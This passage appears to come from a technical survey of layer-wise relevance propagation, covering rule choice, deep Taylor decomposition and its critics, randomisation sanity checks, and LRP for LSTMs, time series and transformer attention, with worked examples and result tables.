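All three use only positive fractions, so they conserve the total and remove negative contributions within the first layer. A pixel can still have negative relevance if the neurons above it do. The table shows the maps for the sample (3, 2). Each map uses LRP-0 at the output and a different rule in the first layer.

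| Rule in the first layer | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| w² | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| zᴮ, range 0 to 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5 |

One prediction of one network thus has eight maps, and the relevance of x₂ ranges from −2 to 2.5.

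The flat rule would give x₁ and x₂ equal relevance for every sample, because each hidden neuron in the example receives both inputs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore call it unsuitable for fully connected layers. In a convolutional layer, the rule spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over the small window that neuron covers. Applying it to more layers makes the map coarser. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it for all convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-16, the map was a blurred patch showing roughly where the object was. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the w² rule, combining it with LRP-αβ in the higher layers.

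### Deep Taylor decomposition

The usual theoretical justification for these rules is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and others published in 2017. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. If the function is zero at the chosen point, called the root point, the slope terms account for the whole output, and each term belongs to one input:

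Rᵢ = (slope with respect to xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Here x̃ is the root point. A useful root point is hard to find for a whole deep network, so deep Taylor decomposition expands the relevance of one neuron at a time, in terms of the neurons that feed it.

For h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, the slopes are 2 and −1, and every point where x₂ = 2x₁ is a possible root. Each rule corresponds to a different root. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) restates the general derivations, and the table shows them applied to the sample (3, 2).

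| Rule | Root point for h₁ | Message to x₁ | Message to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 6 | −2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.6, 1.2) | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| w² | (1.4, 2.8) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| zᴮ, range 0 to 4 | (1.5, 3) | 3 | 1 |

The w² rule uses the root closest to the sample. The z⁺ rule uses a root that lowers only x₁ and leaves x₂ at its actual value, so x₂ gets no relevance. Under each rule, the messages add up to 4, the relevance of h₁.

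To extend this to many layers, the theory assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. The neuron then behaves like a single ReLU neuron with rescaled weights, and the same rules apply. The 2017 work recommended the z⁺ rule for all layers except the first, where the rule depends on the range of the inputs.

Sixt and Landgraf accept the single-layer derivation but dispute its extension to multiple layers. Their first objection is that the roots may lie outside the region where the expansion is valid. A ReLU network is linear only within regions where the same neurons stay on, and the root must be in the same region as the sample. Applying the expansion layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions, and the rules don't keep the roots inside them. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a random network with three layers of ten neurons, using 1,000 random inputs. If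 a root is in the same region as the sample, the network must have the same gradient at both points. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots met this condition. The network was untrained, so the percentage is weak evidence about practical models, but even one counterexample shows that the theory doesn't guarantee valid roots.

Sixt and Landgraf's other objection concerns the choice of roots. If the roots stay constant within a region, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root. This is a form of input × gradient, and deep Taylor decomposition was meant to avoid the noise in that method. If the roots instead move with the input, the way they move becomes part of the explanation, and a suitable choice can produce any relevance map. They conclude that the theory is too loosely constrained to justify one rule over another.

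This criticism removes a guarantee but does not show that any particular map is wrong. A root point still helps a user understand what a rule compares the input with. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting map describes the network.

### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. By 2019, many users were combining rules, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured whether this helped. Their composite used LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a small ε in the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. Some versions also used the flat rule in the first layer.

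The layers near the output separate the classes, which requires negative evidence. LRP-αβ is a poor fit there because it tends to highlight whatever activates the neurons strongly, for any class. In the convolutional layers, where gradient noise builds up, the same rule produces cleaner maps. For one photograph in the study, of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, using a single rule throughout produced maps that highlighted largely the same areas for both classes, while the composite separated the animals.

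In a larger test, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object. They used VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a shallower network, CaffeNet, on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, which often show several kinds of object. They first checked that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background, since otherwise relevance outside the box might be correct. The table gives the share of positive relevance inside the box divided by the box's share of the image, averaged over the images. Relevance spread evenly over the image would score 1.

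| Rules | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2 and flat first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| LRP-αβ throughout, α = 2 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| LRP-αβ throughout, α = 1 | 1.49 | 1.61 |

LRP-0 was the better single rule in the shallower network and the worst in the deeper one, as we would expect from gradient noise. LRP-αβ did poorly on Pascal VOC, where it also marked objects of other classes. The composite avoided both weaknesses, but its advantage was smaller without the correction for box size. On ImageNet, the composite with α = 1 placed 69.0% of the relevance inside the box, compared with 70.6% for LRP-αβ used throughout with α = 2. The study also tested only localisation, and a map can fall on the object but still misrepresent what the network used.

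*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete set of rules for VGG-16. The first layer uses zᴮ, the convolutional layers use LRP-γ and the fully connected layers use LRP-0. The value of γ falls exponentially from 1 near the input to 0.01 near the output, so the preference for positive evidence fades as the layers become more class-specific. The pooling layers divide relevance in proportion to the squared activations.

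Such a recipe may not work for other networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that LRP-ε works well for language, while LRP-γ and LRP-αβ suit convolutional layers better. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to tune parameters and mix rules for each dataset as the main drawback of these variants.

In recent comparisons, the best rule depended on the network and the measure. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tuned a range of attribution methods on 50 ImageNet images and tested them on 565 others. It scored faithfulness by removing the most relevant pixels and recording how far the class score fell. Among the methods tested, LRP-ε did best in VGG-16 and LRP-γ in ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with connections that skip layers. Gibaru and Nyiri used photographs of pets to test a variant of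 LRP-αβ whose weighting depends on how active each neuron is compared with the most active neuron in its layer. They kept the most relevant 10% of pixels and blurred the rest. VGG-16 still recognised 47% of the photographs with this variant, compared with 41% with the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. A further adjustment raised the variant's figure to 53%.

Users can compare rules on their own model. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four rules on one fixed network, with the same starting score and test graphs, so any difference between the maps must come from the rules. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selects the rules separately for each of three architectures, according to how the output changes when genes are masked. With these rules, LRP has the highest faithfulness of all methods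 in the study. However, the study uses the same evaluation to select the rules and rank the methods, which favours LRP over any method without a comparable choice of settings.

### Do the maps depend on the later layers?

A more serious objection is that some rules largely ignore part of the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check that replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. This destroys the prediction, so a map that explains it should change. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) applied the check to many methods, using 200 images per network. LRP-0 passed, but the maps of several other methods, including LRP-αβ with its usual parameters, stayed nearly the same even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

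Sixt and colleagues also kept the weights fixed and changed only the class to explain. In VGG-16, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 produced almost indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

#### Why the starting point disappears

With α = 1 and β = 0, every neuron divides its relevance into positive fractions that add up to 1. In an example with two neurons per layer, the first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second. The second neuron passes 0.4 to the first neuron below and 0.6 to the second. The table shows how one unit of relevance is distributed after each of several such layers, from two different starting points.

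| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer takes a weighted average of the relevance it receives, and repeated averaging removes the differences. After five layers, the result hardly depends on where the relevance started. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Choosing a different class to explain can then change only the scale and sign of the map, and normalising the colours removes the scale.

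Sixt and colleagues prove this for sequences of non-negative matrices that converge, except in cases such as matrices whose columns do not overlap. The example network at (3, 2) is an exception because the rule sends all of h₁'s relevance to x₁ and all of h₂'s to x₂. Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly than fully connected layers because each neuron covers only a small window.

One test of the effect, which doesn't randomise any weights, starts the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and compares the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. All methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99 in the tested networks, though the rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly in VGG-16.

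Negative fractions can prevent this convergence. Suppose that each neuron sends 1.5 times its relevance to one neuron below and −0.5 times its relevance to the other. The difference between the two starting points then doubles in every layer. The result still depends on the starting point, but large positive and negative values build up and cancel in the total. Sixt and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice, where large values of α and β reduced the convergence but produced noisy maps.

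Composites only partly solve the problem. In VGG-16, using LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers made the maps respond to randomisation. The later layers could make regions of the image brighter or darker, but they could not change the fine detail within them. In ResNet-50, the composite did not remove the convergence. This network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so small filters soon mix the whole image.

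#### The reply

Binder and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, argue that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. They begin by noting that several LRP variants score worse than the gradient and input × gradient under randomisation, but clearly better on tests that measure how the output changes when parts of the image are blurred.

The similarity score partly explains this. Randomisation tests often compare maps by the structural similarity index, which depends on how the values of the two maps vary together. Two maps of pure noise do not vary together, so they score near zero and pass the test. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated maps minimise the expected score under mild conditions. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient-based methods pass for the wrong reason.

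Randomisation also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever the weights above them, and a correct map should show it as irrelevant before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 five times and found that such areas remained irrelevant. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry information past the randomised weights. The class scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not change completely either.

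#### What survives of the objection

The reply is a sound argument against using the randomisation test to rank methods. Maps can stay similar after the weights are randomised even if the method uses the weights, and maps that change a lot can still be uninformative. Binder and colleagues still accept that a good map should depend on the network's parameters.

The reply does not address the result on non-negative matrices, and it does not affect the cat and spaniel maps, since that comparison involves no random weights. Sixt and Landgraf later added a similar case. In an earlier benchmark, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 had highlighted the right objects for a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. The two researchers trained a network of the same kind and compared 1,000 maps. Asking a different question changed the highlighted objects, because this network mixes the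 question with the image features halfway through. Explaining a wrong answer instead of the correct one did not visibly change the map, so the map showed what the question was about but not why the network gave its answer.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a related interpretation, that such maps represent the input information the network used in its decision rather than a score for each input. This may be enough for some purposes, but a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another should not use the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer. With a composite, a simple precaution is to compute maps for two competing classes and check that they differ in more than overall strength. Binder and colleagues' setup, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, addresses the objection better than the older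 uniform rules, though the result for ResNet-50 shows that this depends on the architecture.

### The αβ family as a game

Deep Taylor decomposition justifies α = 1 and β = 0 but doesn't give a mathematical model for the rest of the αβ family. *Playing the Network Backward* provides one by treating the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the input, one neuron at a time. At an active neuron, play continues along either the positive or the negative weights, and the turn passes to the other player if the weight is negative. The player whose turn it is then picks the next neuron at random, with larger contributions more likely to be picked.

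The temperature, τ, controls the strength of this preference. The probability of picking a neuron is proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. Contributions of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 75% and 25% at τ = 1, and 90% and 10% at τ = 0.5. At τ = 1, the probabilities are the same fractions that LRP-αβ uses. The relevance of an input is then the output multiplied by the difference between the total weighted visits during one player's turns and the total during the other's. The parameters α and β set the weights of the two kinds of path, and a stabilising ε becomes an option to leave the game early.

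In the example network with α = 1 and β = 0, only paths with positive contributions count. Such a path goes through h₁ to x₁ with a probability of 4/5 and through h₂ to x₂ with a probability of 1/5. Multiplying these probabilities by the output of 5 gives the relevance map (4, 1), the same as before.

The game is also relevant to the dispute over randomised weights, because it describes the paths that relevance takes as well as the final map. *Playing the Network Backward* measures the distance between the path distributions of a trained and a randomised network. This distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised, even for images whose maps stayed similar. The backward calculation therefore does depend on the later layers, but that information is lost when the paths are added up into one value per pixel. Knowing where the information is lost does not fix the map, which is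 all that most users see. In a vision transformer, an image classifier built on attention, LRP-αβ maps kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals after complete randomisation, the highest of any method in the comparison.

Changing the rules of the game produces new propagation rules. For example, lowering the temperature τ concentrates relevance on the strongest paths. In the same vision transformer, a tuned version with τ = 0.4 placed 71% of the relevance on the object, compared with 51% for the ordinary rule with α = 2 and β = 1 and 64% for LRP-γ. The tuned version was less faithful than LRP-γ, because removing the pixels it marked as most relevant lowered the class score less. Its maps were also more sensitive to small changes in the image. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that a network does not determine a single game and that other games may give other insights.

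## Assigning relevance to time steps and tokens

A convolutional network treats a time series like an image that is one pixel high. Its filters slide along the time axis, so the propagation rules for images apply unchanged and every time step receives a relevance. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) explain two such networks in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*. One recognises spoken digits from recordings of 8,000 values each, and the other sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG) into five types. For the digit network, they used a composite like those for photographs, with the rule α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the fully connected ones.

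Many time series have several values per time step, for example one per sensor. Users usually add up the relevance of these values to get a single number for the step. This sum can hide positive and negative contributions that cancel.

Recurrent networks and transformers need additional rules because they multiply neurons' outputs together, and the rules in the previous sections only divide relevance among the terms of a sum.

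### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to combine the current input with a hidden state, which carries information from earlier steps. To apply LRP, the user unrolls the network, which means treating each time step as a separate layer. This turns the recurrent network into a feed-forward one whose inputs enter at different depths.

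For example, suppose the hidden state is hₜ = xₜ + 0.5hₜ₋₁, starting from zero, and the output is the state after three steps. The series (4, 2, 3) produces the states 4, 4 and 5. LRP-0 divides the output of 5 into 3 for x₃ and 2 for the previous state. That state consists of 2 from x₂ and 2 from the state before it, so its relevance splits into 1 and 1. The relevance map is (1, 1, 3). Although x₁ is the largest input, its relevance is only 1 because the network halves its contribution twice.

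### Gates in an LSTM

Most recurrent networks in the LRP literature are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM stores information in memory cells, which it updates at each time step:

cₜ = iₜzₜ + fₜcₜ₋₁  and  yₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the content of a cell and yₜ is its output. The signal zₜ is new information, which the network computes from the current input and the previous outputs. The other three quantities are gates with values between 0 and 1. The input gate iₜ sets how much of the signal enters the cell, the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old content remains, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the content passes to the rest of the network.

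LRP-0 can divide the sum in the first equation but not the products. If a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8 are multiplied to give 0.4, neither factor supplies a separate part of the result, and setting either to zero would remove all of it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares four ways to divide the relevance of a product. Two of them use the weighted sums that the gate and the signal had before their non-linear functions were applied. The table shows how each method divides a relevance of 6 when the gate's weighted sum is −1 and the signal's is 3.

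| Rule | How it divides relevance | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | The signal takes everything | 0 | 6 |
| LRP-prop | In proportion to the weighted sums | −3 | 9 |
| LRP-abs | In proportion to their absolute values | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| LRP-half | Equally | 3 | 3 |

LRP-prop resembles LRP-0 but lacks its justification, because the network never adds the two weighted sums. The argument for LRP-all is that a gate controls the flow of information but isn't information itself. The rule in effect treats the gate as a fixed weight on the signal.

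Arras and colleagues also derive LRP-all from deep Taylor decomposition. They model the relevance of the product as a constant times the sigmoid of the gate's sum times the tanh of the signal's sum. A sigmoid is never zero, so this expression is zero only if the signal's sum is zero. The nearest root point therefore differs from the actual values only in the signal's sum, so the gate receives no relevance. The derivation is exact only if the signal uses a ReLU or no non-linearity, since tanh flattens out for large sums. Sixt and Landgraf object to deep Taylor decomposition, so experiments are a better reason to trust the rule than this derivation.

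### Tests with known answers

For their main test, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add two numbers. Each series contained the two numbers at random steps, and irrelevant numbers in a separate channel at all other steps. The networks, each with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters, solved the task almost perfectly. A good explanation should therefore give each of the two numbers a relevance that rises with its value, and give the other steps zero relevance. The table shows averages over 50 trained networks.

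| Rule | Correlation of relevance with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| LRP-half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| LRP-abs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |
| LRP-prop | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |

Input × gradient and occlusion (here, setting one input at a time to zero) also passed this test. Subtraction was harder because the network has to store which number came first. Of the seven methods compared, only LRP-all and input × gradient gave the correct result, a correlation near 1 for the first number and near −1 for the second. Occlusion failed, probably because removing the first number turns the second into the first, so the network no longer subtracts it. The change in output after deleting an input is therefore not always a reliable standard for judging an explanation.

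LRP-all also did best among the four rules on real text. Arras and colleagues removed up to five words from each of 1,849 film review sentences, starting with the most relevant words in sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. Removing the words LRP-all ranked as most relevant lowered accuracy about as much as removing those ranked highest by occlusion. The other three LRP rules were barely better than choosing words at random.

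These results support LRP-all for standard LSTMs, but the arithmetic test used the smallest possible network. With more memory cells, LRP-all gave worse results. Arras and colleagues suspect that the larger networks also used gates to store the numbers, which would contradict the assumption behind the rule.

Another of their experiments shows that LRP-all can miss a relevant event. In a simple game, an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The agent receives its reward at the end. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict this reward from the sequence of moves and events. In the example they show, LRP-all gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. The network had stored the pickup and used it to open the input gate for later coins. LRP-prop and LRP-half both gave relevance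 to the moneybag because they send relevance through the gate, although a small part of the total stayed in the cell.

A time step with zero relevance under LRP-all may therefore still have determined how the network processed later steps. If an event could act as a switch, the user can compare the LRP-all map with one from LRP-half, or remove the event and see whether the prediction changes.

### Why relevance can gather at one end of a series

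The forget gate determines how far back relevance reaches. Suppose that step t added an amount pₜ = iₜzₜ to a memory cell, and that the signal depends only on the current input. Applying LRP-all to the products and LRP-0 to the sums gives that contribution the relevance

Rₜ = (fₜ₊₁ · fₜ₊₂ · … · f_T) · pₜ · k

where T is the last step and k is the relevance of the final cell content divided by that content. The factor k is the same for every step, so differences over time come from the amount pₜ and from the product of the later forget gates. If every forget gate is 0.9, the product falls to 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.005 after 50. This decay is not an error of LRP, because the memory of step t faded by the same factor during the prediction. Arras and colleagues propose LSTM variants that keep the forget gate at 1, which removes the decay from both the network and the map.

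Lee and Chan (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for searching frequency characteristics in Parkinson’s disease tremor*, found a pronounced case of this pattern. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, which contains one LSTM that reads the series forwards and another that reads it backwards, to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease, people with essential tremor and healthy people by their arm movements. Each time step held 105 values for the strength of the movement at 35 frequencies in three parts of the arm. Nearly all relevance fell on the two ends of the series. According to Lee and Chan, this is because the forward LSTM mostly retains information from the last steps and the backward LSTM from the first ones, while the forget gates discard the rest.

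They checked this by keeping only the beginning and end of each recording. Accuracy was about the same with 20 steps from each end and fell when they kept fewer. The middle therefore added little to the network's accuracy, as the maps suggested, though this result alone does not prove that the forget gates were responsible. The peaks at the ends reflect how this architecture processes a series, and the disease may also show in the middle of a movement. A tremor is a repeated oscillation, so a network that averages over all time steps could detect it elsewhere in the recording.

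### When scores explode at early time steps

The propagation rule can also concentrate relevance at early time steps. In a network where all inputs enter at the first layer, a rule that enlarges the total relevance by a constant factor per layer only changes the scale of the map. In an unrolled recurrent network, relevance for earlier inputs passes through more layers, so it is multiplied by the factor more times. For example, a factor of 1.5 per step compounds to about 3,300 over 20 steps.

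*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* tests LRP on series of 100 steps in which only step 80 varies with the class. A simple recurrent network learned to classify these series with 100% accuracy, so a correct map should highlight step 80. The experiment used LRP-αβ with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which breaks the condition α − β = 1, and relevance exploded at the early steps. Normalisation divides the portions that each neuron sends by their sum, so that they add up to 1. With it, step 80 had by far the highest relevance.

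This result shows that settings that are harmless in an image classifier can cause problems in a recurrent network. It is not evidence against the usual LRP rules, which already conserve relevance approximately. With recurrent networks, users should check the total relevance at each unrolled layer, counting both the relevance of the hidden state and the relevance that has already reached later inputs.

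### When a time step is the wrong unit

A relevance map can be hard to interpret even when it conserves relevance and matches the network's calculation. For example, a network that recognises a tone by its frequency responds to a repeated pattern, so no single peak or trough is important in itself. The peaks also fall at different time steps in different recordings. For such a network, LRP spreads relevance over the whole recording, and the map doesn't show which frequency the network detected.

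Vielhaben and colleagues solve this with a virtual inspection layer. The discrete Fourier transform breaks a series into waves of different frequencies, and its inverse adds the waves to recover the series. The user places both transforms in front of the trained network. They cancel out, so the prediction is unchanged and the network needs no retraining. The inverse transform now acts as an extra layer whose inputs are frequencies. Because it is a weighted sum, LRP-0 can carry relevance back through it to the frequencies.

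The example network illustrates this if x₁ and x₂ are two successive time steps. The Fourier transform of a two-step series consists of its average and an alternating part, which raises one step and lowers the other. For the sample (3, 2), the average is 2.5 and the alternating part is 0.5, so x₁ = 2.5 + 0.5 and x₂ = 2.5 − 0.5. LRP-0 divides each time step's relevance between the average and the alternating part in these proportions. The table shows the results for the maps of class A, whose score is h₁ + h₂, and class B, whose score is h₁ − h₂.

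| | Relevance | To the average | To the alternating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, x₁ | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Class A, x₂ | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| **Class A, total** | **5** | **5** | **0** |
| Class B, x₁ | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Class B, x₂ | −6 | −7.5 | 1.5 |
| **Class B, total** | **3** | **0** | **3** |

The totals match the scores of 5 and 3. Unlike the maps over time steps, they also show that near this sample the score of A, which equals x₁ + x₂, depends only on the average of the steps, and the score of B, which equals 3x₁ − 3x₂, depends only on their difference.

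For a longer series, the formula for frequency k is

R_k = (r_k / √N) · Σₙ cos(2πkn/N − φ_k) · Rₙ/xₙ

where N is the number of time steps, and r_k and φ_k are the strength and phase of the wave.

#### The main experiment

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on artificial series of 2,560 steps, which combined several waves with noise. A network with two hidden layers detected which of four target frequencies were present with over 99% accuracy. They therefore assumed that it used the right frequencies, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on them. They also tried a time-frequency version, which applies the transform to short windows so that the map shows when a frequency mattered.

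| Map | LRP, little noise | LRP, much noise | Sensitivity, little noise | Sensitivity, much noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Windows of half the series | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Windows of a tenth of the series | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

LRP placed most of its relevance on the right frequencies. Shorter windows lowered its score because they cannot separate similar frequencies, so a user who wants to know when a frequency mattered will be less certain which frequency it was. Input × gradient and integrated gradients scored the same as LRP because the network was close to linear. The experiment therefore supports the inspection layer but provides little evidence of LRP's advantages over those methods.

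The differences were larger for the spoken-digit network. Starting from silence, Vielhaben and colleagues added the most relevant frequencies first and recorded the probability of the correct digit. Averaged over the whole process, this probability was 0.66 for LRP, 0.60 for integrated gradients and 0.51 for input × gradient.

#### Finding shortcuts in sound and heartbeats

In another experiment, Vielhaben and colleagues added low-frequency noise to every recording of a spoken "zero" and trained a digit classifier on the result. The classifier learned the shortcut and classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the spoken digit. Its relevance map over time steps differed from a normal classifier's mainly in the silence before and after the word. The difference was obvious in the map over frequencies, because relevance had moved to the range below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

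The ECG network's relevance maps over time appeared to highlight the sharp spike of the heartbeat, which cardiologists also use. After the transform, however, the largest relevance in 44.3% of the test samples was at frequency zero, the mean of the signal. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. This needs a further check, because a contribution depends on what an input of zero represents. If the recordings have a large offset, the mean is a large input and can receive much relevance even if it varies little between classes. A user could shift the mean of each recording and see whether the predicted type changes.

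The inspection layer treats each channel separately, so it doesn't reveal combinations of channels. If the network detects a single event, such as one missed beat, a map over time steps is easier to read than one over frequencies.

### What attention and layer normalisation do to conservation

Transformers divide their input into tokens, such as pieces of words in a text or patches of an image, and represent each token as a vector. Attention lets tokens exchange information in three steps:

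Z = QKᵀ/√d,  A = softmax(Z),  O = AV

The network computes the matrices Q, K and V, which hold the queries, keys and values, from the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Comparing queries with keys gives the scores in Z. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights A, which determine how much every other token contributes to each token's output. The output O is the average of the values, weighted by A.

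Both QKᵀ and AV are products of quantities that depend on the input, so ordinary input × gradient does not conserve relevance. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, it assigns 6 to each factor, which doubles the total. The softmax causes a different problem because it produces equal, positive weights even when all scores in Z are zero. The scores do not account for these weights, so the softmax has to absorb any relevance the weights receive, as a bias does.

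Layer normalisation has the opposite effect to a product, because the relevance behind it adds up to zero, however large the output is. The layer subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values also doubles the standard deviation, so the result stays the same and the output's slope in that direction is zero. This slope equals the sum of input × gradient over the token's values, which is the total relevance behind the layer. Batch normalisation avoids the problem after training because its standard deviation is fixed.

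The usual remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass, which makes layer normalisation linear. Ali and colleagues introduced such rules for layer normalisation and attention in 2022 to restore conservation.

### Fixed attention weights or AttnLRP

CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. LRP-all treats the gates of an LSTM the same way. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides relevance equally between the weights and the values, as LRP-half does between gates and signals in an LSTM. It then propagates the weights' share through the softmax to the queries and keys.

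A small example shows the difference. Suppose that an output takes information from two tokens with values 4 and 8. Their scores in Z are 1.1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP assigns relevances of 3 and 2 to the values. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 1 to the values and the same amounts to the weights. Its softmax rule is

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ))

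which gives 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 2.5) = −0.41 for the first token's score and 0 for the second's. The softmax absorbs the remaining 2.91.

The negative value shows that the first token's high score lowered the output. It drew attention away from the larger value, so the output was 5 instead of the 6 that equal weights would have given. CP-LRP cannot show this effect, and Achtibat and colleagues criticised it for ignoring the attention weights. Including the weights makes the backward path longer, since it then runs through two products and a softmax, and creates more places where relevance can be assigned incorrectly.

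#### Dependence on the order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance. In the paper's example, a network computes x₁x₂x₃ with the inputs 2, 3 and 4. It can multiply the first two inputs first or the last two first. Both orders give 24, but the rule assigns relevance to the inputs differently in each case.

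| Order of calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The rule halves relevance at each product, so an input that passes through two products receives half as much as an input that passes through one. Yet the function is the same in both cases, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24.

To test whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two image classifiers with attention but no softmax. Without the softmax, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal, so the two classifiers could share weights and give identical predictions, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79. Part of an AttnLRP map can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation. An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment does not establish how often the problem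 affects standard models.

Invariance alone doesn't make an explanation good. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for the two classifiers, but the maps' correlation with the effect of removing individual pixels was −0.37. For AttnLRP, that correlation was 0.07 for one classifier and −0.07 for the other.

#### Comparison with leave-one-out scores

You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP in the language model BERT, which they fine-tuned on two sets of film reviews, SST (short sentences) and IMDB (longer texts). They checked the relevance scores against leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output falls when a particular token is hidden from the model. They also removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance. The removal score in the table is the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, so higher values are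 better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out scores. Switching off the softmax rule in individual layers helped most in the middle and later ones. You et al. attribute this to the rule's linear approximation, which describes small changes in the scores and can miss what happens when a token is removed. On IMDB, the two methods performed almost equally well.

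The removal scores are more favorable to AttnLRP than the correlations are. AttnLRP had the higher removal score on SST, and both LRP methods scored about twice as high as leave-one-out on IMDB. A long review often expresses the same opinion several times, so removing one word may barely change the prediction even if the words together decide it. Leave-one-out then gives all of those words low scores. Occlusion, which works in the same way, failed the subtraction test, which is another reason not to treat agreement with leave-one-out as proof of a good explanation.

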